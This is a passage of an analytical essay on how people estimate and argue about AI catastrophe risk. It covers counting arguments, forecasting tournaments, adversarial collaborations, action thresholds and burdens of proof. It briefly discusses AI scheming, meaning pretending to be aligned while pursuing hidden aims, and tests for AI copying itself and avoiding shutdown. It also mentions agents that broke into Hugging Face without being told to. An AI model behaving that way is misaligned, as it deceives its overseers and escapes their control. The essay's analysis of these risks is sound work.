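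There are also policies between stopping AI development and continuing it without safeguards. Aschenbrenner opposed a six-month pause in 2023 and thought America had to stay ahead of China, but he still wanted a huge programme of alignment research and independent auditors to test powerful models before release.

### Inferring danger from ignorance

Ignorance can be used to justify high estimates of risk as easily as low ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the usual way of reaching a high estimate. A superintelligent system could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to think training will produce one of those, the argument goes, the system will probably want something that kills people. Mowshowitz comes close to this argument when he says that a radical agnostic should consider most possible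 arrangements of matter, few of which contain anything people value. Most possible arrangements of bricks aren't houses either, but that is little evidence of what a builder will produce.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticised a version of this argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. According to the argument, a schemer could have almost any secret aim and still behave well in training, while an honest system has to have the right one. More possible schemers than honest systems would therefore score well, which suggests that training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same kind of counting, neural networks should never work. Networks learn general patterns even though they have far more ways to memorise their training examples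 and fail on everything else.

A defender of counting arguments replied that before anyone had trained a network, it would have been reasonable to give failure a substantial probability. If so, the count was only a starting estimate, and experience with real networks overturned it. Evidence about real systems should likewise override a count of possible schemers.

Alexander proposed a rule for total ignorance. Someone who has no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should put the probability at 50%, and anyone who gives another figure needs a specific argument for it. He was trying to stop Cowen from claiming total uncertainty and then treating the risk as remote. But the 50% figure also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. The table gives each possibility in a list the same probability, then adds up the probabilities of those that count as an AI catastrophe.

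| How someone divides the future | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% |
| AI never gets far ahead of people; it does and things go well; it does and causes a catastrophe | 33% |
| AI never gets far ahead; it does and people keep control; it does and treats people well; it kills everyone; it takes control for good but leaves people alive | 40% |

All three lists describe the same future, and a person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer any of them. Applying the 50% rule to one statement at a time is worse, because it gives 50% to both "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will take control for good but leave people alive". Since both can't happen, the probabilities add up to 100%, and a catastrophe would be certain.

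Alexander didn't get his 33% from this rule. He said he had thought about the question a lot. Anyone who knows enough to choose a sensible list isn't totally ignorant, so although he is right that pure uncertainty can't justify 1%, it can't justify 50% either.

### Whether governments should use these numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a careful case against relying on any such probability. They argue that a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that none of the three ways to justify a probability works for extinction by AI. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

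A forecaster can extrapolate from past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for their purposes. No past case is nearly as similar to a superintelligent AI as past drivers are to the ones being insured. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers estimate the risk from giant asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and working out how the frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions around it will develop.

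That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

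Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this cautious forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for her errors is on the order of one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves each score by about a third of a point. It would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Someone who greatly overestimates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record.

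Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but find these less persuasive and set them aside on the political ground that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the figures they rely on.

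Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, however, apply to near-zero estimates as much as to high ones. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million also has no past cases, theory or relevant track record to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor don't publish such an estimate, but they sometimes write as though they had one. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put the limit for an optimist at around 0.015%. They also wrote that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

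Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products sharing the same weaknesses, and that a single leak could defeat the policy. The essay also conceded that the effects of policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which people can support without estimating the probability of extinction. But they also cautiously recommend promoting competition through open releases of AI models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely enough, or far enough off, to justify the risk, so a government that follows it acts as if it had estimated the probability, even if it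 refuses to state one.

Another reader pointed out that a low estimate can also mislead because it may assume that people will act to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, a forecaster may put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% because she expects governments to restrain the laboratories, so we can't conclude from her estimate that restraint is unnecessary.

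In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended numerical estimates of risk. She argued that words like "negligible" also express probabilities, only vaguely, and that numbers show what would change a person's mind. In her example, someone puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-supported cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and if that happened he would raise his estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand.

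Those figures turn out to be inconsistent. A person's credence now can't be lower than the chance of the evidence multiplied by the credence he would have after seeing it:

1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

So he should already think extinction is ten times as likely as he says. Writing the numbers down shows the mistake, even though nobody can check whether one in 100,000 is right.

The same rule makes it hard to be radically uncertain about the future of AI and still assign catastrophe a tiny probability. Someone that uncertain should expect that events may surprise him. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that he will see evidence within ten years that justifies a 20% credence in catastrophe, his credence today must be at least 4%. He can keep it near zero only if he is almost certain that no such evidence will appear, which is a confident prediction about AI.

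## What happens when opposing camps examine each other's arguments

People look hardest for mistakes in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, so even someone willing to change her mind can judge new evidence unfairly. Suppose she reads ten arguments for her view and ten against it, and three on each side contain a serious flaw. She studies the opposing ten closely and finds all three flaws, but she skims the ten she agrees with and finds none. She now counts ten arguments for her view and seven against it, although the two sets were equally good. Because every flaw she found was real, she may never notice that she was unfair.

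### Experiments on unequal checking

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how opposing camps judge the same evidence. They gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half the students, so that neither method always supported deterrence. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was more convincing and better done. After reading both studies, both groups said they held their original views more strongly.

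In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked participants to set their feelings aside and rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of objections, and when they could choose what to read, they tended to choose sources on their own side. Knowing more about politics didn't prevent these biases, perhaps because knowledge makes objections easier to find.

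Later research casts doubt on the idea that unwelcome evidence drives people further apart. Lord and colleagues had relied on the students' own reports of how much their views had changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) and found no sign that unwelcome information strengthened people's opinions. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot used evidence to answer conspiracy believers' particular reasons, after which they lost much of their belief and didn't regain it.

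The bias in judging evidence has held up better. Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues showed 7,040 people summaries of research that were identical except for how morally acceptable the conclusion was. According to the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, people offended by the conclusion were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible, and to complain both that the samples were too small and that anecdotes are more informative than data.

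In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found a remedy for this bias. Telling students to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result removed the bias, while telling them to be objective didn't help. A skeptic can ask the same question about a six-step argument for catastrophe by imagining six equally speculative steps that lead to safety.

### Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and worriers

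In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree investigate the disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

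Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The skeptics had extra reading, including Karnofsky's essays on the most important century, and most of them attended three sessions with experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

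Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than most people define an AI catastrophe. Their definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI rules over billions of people.

| Question | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
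|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outdoes people's mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
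| At least one severe outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' forecasts on the main question never overlapped. At the end, the most worried skeptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs.

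A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 and covers two such studies. According to its abstract on the Wharton School page, neither group changed its long-term estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since each group could list the other's main arguments. One concerned participant summed up the skeptics' view as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires several things to all happen, and the worriers' view as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out the second argument when they listed the other side's best ones. Each person named only three arguments, so the skeptics may have thought it weak, even though it applies their own favourite objection to the claim that humanity will survive.

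Restating an opponent's view may not make people more open to it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes an experiment on attitudes to universal health care, in which participants who imagined an opponent's life and intentions were less receptive and changed their attitudes less than a control group. Both groups had to write an argument the opponent might give, so the reduced openness came from imagining the person, which the AI study didn't ask for.

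### Multi-step theory against slow change

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future. The skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

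The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did. The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The median skeptic expected humans to remain the main force shaping the future for 350 years after 2100, and three of the 11 skeptics said AI would never displace humans. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely or might keep it under control.

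The skeptics wanted demonstrations. One of the best questions for bringing the two sides closer was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1% can't consistently expect to see evidence that would move him far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that AI systems can cause real harm without being told to, but the break-in doesn't obviously settle whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

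Some evidence would divide the participants without favouring either group. Ten participants said that growth above 15% a year would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth to mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting lower risk.

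### Whether the groups followed their own rules

Several skeptics objected to arguments that rest on thought experiments instead of real cases. But another skeptic argued that advanced AI systems would want to protect themselves by stopping anyone from building deadly ones, and another thought a superintelligence would probably be neutral or friendly to humans. Nobody has seen either happen. These were different people, so none of them was necessarily inconsistent, but a rule against untested theories would exclude reassuring ones too.

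Holding the skeptics' median forecasts together also takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gives powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and catastrophe 0.12% must think the risk is at most about 0.13% if powerful AI arrives. If he would put the overall risk at 5% without his reasons for doubt, he can allow at most a 2.4% chance that those reasons are worthless. He could reply that his reason is simple and strong, since killing everyone, including people in remote places, is very hard. The figures partly support him. The skeptics' median rises to 1% for the deaths of most people, and to 7.6% for a wider set of severe outcomes by 2100, which includes the loss of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing. Much of their confidence about extinction therefore comes from the difficulty of the last step, killing everyone, and gives little reassurance about the earlier steps.

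The concerned group had a similar problem. Some of its members argued that base rates are hard to use for a technology without a clear reference class, yet the group had started from a reference class, the species that died out after humans arrived. The averages in Freitas-Groff's estimates depend heavily on which of those species one counts. One member examined this base rate and lowered his forecast as a result.

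A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the group concerned about AI risk trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects or only on this one. He suspected special pleading if it was only this one. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, whatever arguments they usually prefer. The institute lists the question as future research. Answering it would require a similar debate among the same people on an unrelated subject.

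### How recruitment limits the result

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed about AI risk. The skeptics had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, which included months of debate, so people persuaded by the arguments there were unlikely to qualify. The concerned participants came from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Someone who had been worried and then changed her mind would probably not have been recommended. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often argument changes minds in general, and its sample was small, with 11 people on each side.

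Most skeptics were generalist forecasters and the concerned participants were specialists, so nobody can tell whether they treated theory differently because of training, temperament or knowledge of AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolve within about two years, so their distrust of theory is a weaker guide to 2100 than that reputation suggests.

Small changes of mind don't prove bias. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her mind when she hears it again. But Tetlock and his colleagues think bias better explains the 2022 tournament. In the abstract on the Wharton School page, they suggest that people look for confirming evidence when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. They add that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated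 how worried other people were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts also fits an honest belief that the danger begins only with much more capable systems. The overestimates are harder to excuse, since those forecasters could have asked other people how worried they were.

Scientists who can run a decisive test sometimes converge. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* describes a dispute in psychology in which the two camps' confidence moved closer after they saw the results of their joint research. Even then, people seldom abandon a theory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated.

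### What podcast guests rely on

Arguments can be compared even if the people who make them never debate each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion about AI's risks, including those the speaker left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these lists and accepted 196 without reservation.

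Across all subjects, from jobs to extinction, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to justify discounting one side's arguments more than the other's. If every premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, the pessimist's argument would have a 54% chance of being sound and the optimist's 56%. The counts also depend on how finely the models divided each argument. Still, they undermine the idea that optimistic arguments are shorter and simpler than pessimistic ones, at least among people talking at length.

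About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and roughly a third of all claims about cause and effect went unstated. Someone who counts only the stated steps in an argument will therefore miss some of its steps, whichever side is making it.

On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues matched every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. Claims about causes accounted for 40% of the underlying disagreements and forecasts for 26%. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy don't dispute what today's systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with past technologies. Yampolskiy answers that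 one unrecoverable failure would be enough, so past success at keeping up proves little.

Koçak and colleagues didn't judge whether any premise was true. They think these disagreements could narrow as evidence accumulates, because forecasts and claims about causes can be tested. But the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected very little of that evidence before 2030.

### An evening with one advocate

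Newcomers change their views more easily. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

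The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
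| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend, that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and that they studied one event with one speaker. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Without a comparison group, they can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of spending an hour on the subject with other people.

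The gradient can still be explained without assuming that anyone was biased. Newcomers heard arguments they hadn't yet taken into account, while most people who knew the arguments well already had. But the newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. They had heard a practised advocate for one conclusion, and a practised skeptic might have moved them just as far the other way.

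## When unequal scrutiny is justified

Some unequal treatment is sensible, as when a car inspector checks the brakes before the radio. But people can treat arguments about AI unequally in four ways, and a good reason for one is often a bad reason for another.

Ana's wait at the café illustrates all four. Suppose she left her medicine in Ben's car, needs it by two o'clock, and hasn't told him it's there. Her credence that he has forgotten lunch should stay at 50%, because medicine he doesn't know about can't affect his memory. But she needs more evidence before asserting something that her health depends on. She might tell a waiter that Ben is coming, to keep the table, but she shouldn't tell her doctor that the medicine is on its way. Her action threshold, the probability at which a risk warrants a response, falls. She might go on waiting for a lunch companion who had probably forgotten,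 but with her medicine in his car, she should set off for a pharmacy even if the chance that he has forgotten is perhaps 5%. She should also put more effort into checking, by ringing Ben's office as well as his phone.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

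His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted the problem six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, then gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

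If the managers' figure had been right, launching might have been reasonable. Their mistake was largely to underestimate the risk by a factor of about a thousand, so the disaster supports Price's advice to listen to experts more directly than it supports a low bar.

He also compares an emergency room with a criminal trial. Emergency doctors examine many people who turn out to be fine so that they don't send a heart attack patient home, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. A doctor who admits a patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack still thinks the patient probably isn't having one.

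Price uses the accident rate in commercial aviation to suggest a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end humanity, such as AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident. With eight billion people at risk, that limit amounts to 800 expected deaths, and it is close to the 1.5 in ten million that Ord and colleagues calculated for the collider. But Price doesn't say whether a "flight" corresponds to one AI model, one year or the whole technology, and the limit means something different in each case.

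The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance, 12,000 times Price's limit of one in ten million. By his rule, even the skeptics should take the risk seriously. Someone who wants the risk investigated has to show only that its probability exceeds that limit, while someone who wants to dismiss it has to show that it doesn't. The rule doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is likely, so Soares still has to justify his 90% estimate in full.

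### How sure a scientist has to be

Price took the emergency room and trial examples from Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, which develops an older argument about the consequences of error. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anybody had consciously asked.

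Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report a hypothesis's probability and let other people decide how to act on it, rather than accept or reject the hypothesis themselves. The same probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them.

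Rudner had anticipated this. Anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Douglas adds a practical difficulty. Epidemiologists, for example, often learn causes of death from death certificates, whose error rate for rare cancers is poorly known. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are in a worse position, so Jeffrey's division of labor is hard to follow exactly, but it is still a good aim because a government and a hospital may need different thresholds for the same risk.

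Even people who want scientists to consider the costs of error don't count those costs as evidence. In *Values in Science*, Douglas says they may help a scientist judge whether she has enough evidence, but wanting a drug to be safe is no reason to think it is. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, are stricter. They think social costs should affect practical decisions but not the standard of evidence within science, partly because people who disagree about values would otherwise struggle to agree about facts. On either view, how bad extinction would be doesn't make it more likely.

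### Working out an action threshold

Jeffrey's method for making decisions is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. For a response that reduces a risk, this gives a simple rule:

action threshold = cost of the response ÷ (loss from a catastrophe × share of the risk the response removes)

This table uses invented figures, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1,000 times the cost of having outsiders test a model before its release.

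| Response | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth doing if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | 1 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Six-month delay | 10 | 25% | 4% |
| Ten-year ban | 200 | 50% | 40% |

Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance should support the testing and the delay but oppose the ban. Someone who gives it 1% should support only the testing. Neither needs to change her estimate to reach these conclusions.

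This calculation already counts the stakes in the loss, so a forecaster who also adjusts her probability for them counts them twice. Suppose she believes the probability is 2% but reports 10% to be safe. A government using the table would impose the six-month delay, which isn't worthwhile at 2% by its own figures. A forecaster who lowered 2% to 0.1% because she feared overregulation would make the same mistake, and the government would skip the outside testing.

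### False alarms and enormous stakes

The burden of proof for a response to AI should depend partly on how much harm a false alarm would do. An emergency room can tolerate many false alarms because each takes only a few hours and some tests. A ten-year ban is more like a criminal conviction, since it takes something important from people who may have done nothing wrong. So the emergency-room half of Price's comparison fits outside testing, while the conviction half fits a ban, which needs a heavier burden of proof.

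A false alarm can also deprive people of benefits. Douglas notes that doctors rightly accept weaker evidence for a new drug if the disease is deadly and has no other treatment. If AI could cure such diseases, patients dying of them might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. But humanity as a whole has no comparable reason to take that risk, because Freitas-Groff's average for other known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, was only about 0.005% over 50 years.

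The problem is more serious if the loss is much larger, perhaps because extinction would also prevent all future lives. If the loss is a thousand times the table's figure, every threshold falls by a factor of a thousand. The ban becomes worthwhile at 0.04%, so even the median skeptic, at 0.12%, would have to support it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, goes further and suggests that even the tiniest probability counts against skepticism once we multiply it by the infinite value of the universe.

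Philosophers call the general worry Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth handing over your wallet. Price accepts that his principle could prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed it risked a large enough disaster. He answers that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer to someone who puts the chance at 0.12%. It doesn't help with someone who puts it at one in a billion, because that person disputes the claimed probabilities. His answer also sets no limit on how drastic a response a vast loss could justify.

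A better answer is that drastic responses can be catastrophic too. Suppose the ban has a 5% chance of backfiring and causing an equally large loss. Since the ban removes only 50% of the original risk, that risk must exceed 10% to justify it, however large the loss. Outside testing adds hardly any risk, so a very low probability of catastrophe is enough to justify it. Yampolskiy's appeal to infinite value has the same problem, because he also says that safe superintelligence might solve all the other existential threats. The infinite value of the universe would then also count in favor of building it.

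### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy wants developers to carry the burden of proof. They would have to show that their AI is safe at every level of capability and for as long as people use it, and safety researchers wouldn't have to show that it is dangerous. A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A juror who is 80% sure that a defendant is guilty should usually acquit, even though she is still 80% sure. Similarly, a developer might not be allowed to release a system that is probably safe.

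Nobody could meet Yampolskiy's standard. He compares it to proving that a pit bull is safe around everyone, and concedes that the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", which is true of almost any system. He therefore falls back on the precautionary principle, which recommends preventing serious or irreversible harm even if the harm is unlikely and the evidence for it is weak. Opponents of a ban could invoke the same principle, because a ban might also do irreversible harm.

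Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose a burden of proof that developers might be able to meet. A regulator would set thresholds for particular risks, and a developer would have to present evidence that its work kept those risks below them. The evidence could cover its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies. If the threshold were a probability of extinction, the regulator would face Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can estimate that probability reliably. But an inspector doesn't need to know how likely extinction is to find out whether a company can shut a system down.

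Some researchers have asked for mathematical proof of safety before launch. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) notes that this could delay the launch. A delay might be welcome if every developer had to wait, but if only the careful ones waited, the first superintelligence would come from a careless one. The paper separately notes that a coding error or hardware fault could make a correct safety technique fail.

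### Selection effects and commercial interests

People may also have reason to check one side harder because of who is making its arguments. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere complains that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put as much effort into the opposite case. People who find the idea absurd usually move on to something else. Another forecaster he quotes compares this to Christianity, whose full-time apologists have an answer to every common objection and outnumber its full-time critics.

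Suppose every ten people who look for good arguments for a conclusion find two if it is true and one if it is false. A hundred people look for arguments that AI is dangerous, and ten look for arguments that it is safe. If AI is dangerous, they will find 20 arguments for danger and one for safety, and if it is safe, they will find ten for danger and two for safety. So a reader who sees ten arguments for danger and two for safety is seeing what she should expect if AI is safe, though the five-to-one ratio might make her think the case for danger is stronger.

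This kind of selection bears on her credence because it changes how much evidence the number of arguments provides. It matters much less for an argument she has read and can check herself. The forecaster who made the comparison with apologetics points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also had many prepared replies to creationists.

Swoboda and colleagues described much the same shortage of developed skeptical work and took it as a weakness of the skeptics' position. They are right that an undeveloped argument is untested. But it is also probably weaker than it would be after years of work, so refuting it shows less about whether the skeptics are right. Sempere notes that advocates can answer each skeptic individually because each has a different objection. This can be misleading. An advocate could fairly call several of Hanania's eight reasons for doubt unlikely, one at a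 time, but Hanania still estimates an 88% chance that at least one is right.

Sempere also distrusts the social pressure. He thinks people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of the risk because the movement's leaders there treat high estimates as the rational ones. He also thinks a rationality camp for young people that he took part in made participants more receptive to strange ideas, true or false, by taking them away from their normal lives. These are personal impressions, and he says he is mostly reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds. If he is right, fifty people who persuaded one another should count as far fewer than fifty independent opinions, though this doesn't make the arguments that persuaded them any better or worse.

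His own estimate is about 10%, and he doubts that a much higher figure would make a great difference in practice. By the table's numbers, he is right about testing and delay, but the ban is worthwhile at 80% and not at 10%.

Commercial interest gives people a reason to distrust reassurances. Yampolskiy recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also discloses that he would benefit if AI safety research flourished. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which the evidence left room for judgment. Researchers examined slides of liver tissue from rats they had dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Officials in Maine used an industry-sponsored re-examination to weaken the state's water-quality standards.

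A speaker's motive should affect how much people believe a claim when they have to take the speaker's word for it. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model is safe. The company that built it would announce that it was safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.1 and raises her confidence to about 81%. Approval from an outside reviewer who would approve 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones would raise it to about 95%. A warning from a campaign group that would issue one whatever it found should move her as little as the company's announcement does.

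Admissions against interest deserve more weight. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to raise its own risk rating from "very low" to "low", so the change is better evidence than another reassurance would have been. Critics sometimes reply that frightening talk helps AI companies attract investment. If they are right, such admissions deserve less weight.

Price thinks decision makers should filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the motives affect the credibility of the advice. The same rule should protect people who give reassurances. If a company publishes a test that anybody can repeat, its motive is a reason to repeat the test. Once somebody independent gets the same result, the motive is no longer a reason to doubt that result.

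### Which inequalities survive

| Reason for inequality | Credence | Evidence needed to assert a claim | Action threshold | Effort spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of mistake would be far worse | No change | Higher for the claim that would do more harm if false | Lower for responses that prevent the worse mistake | More on claims that could change the decision |
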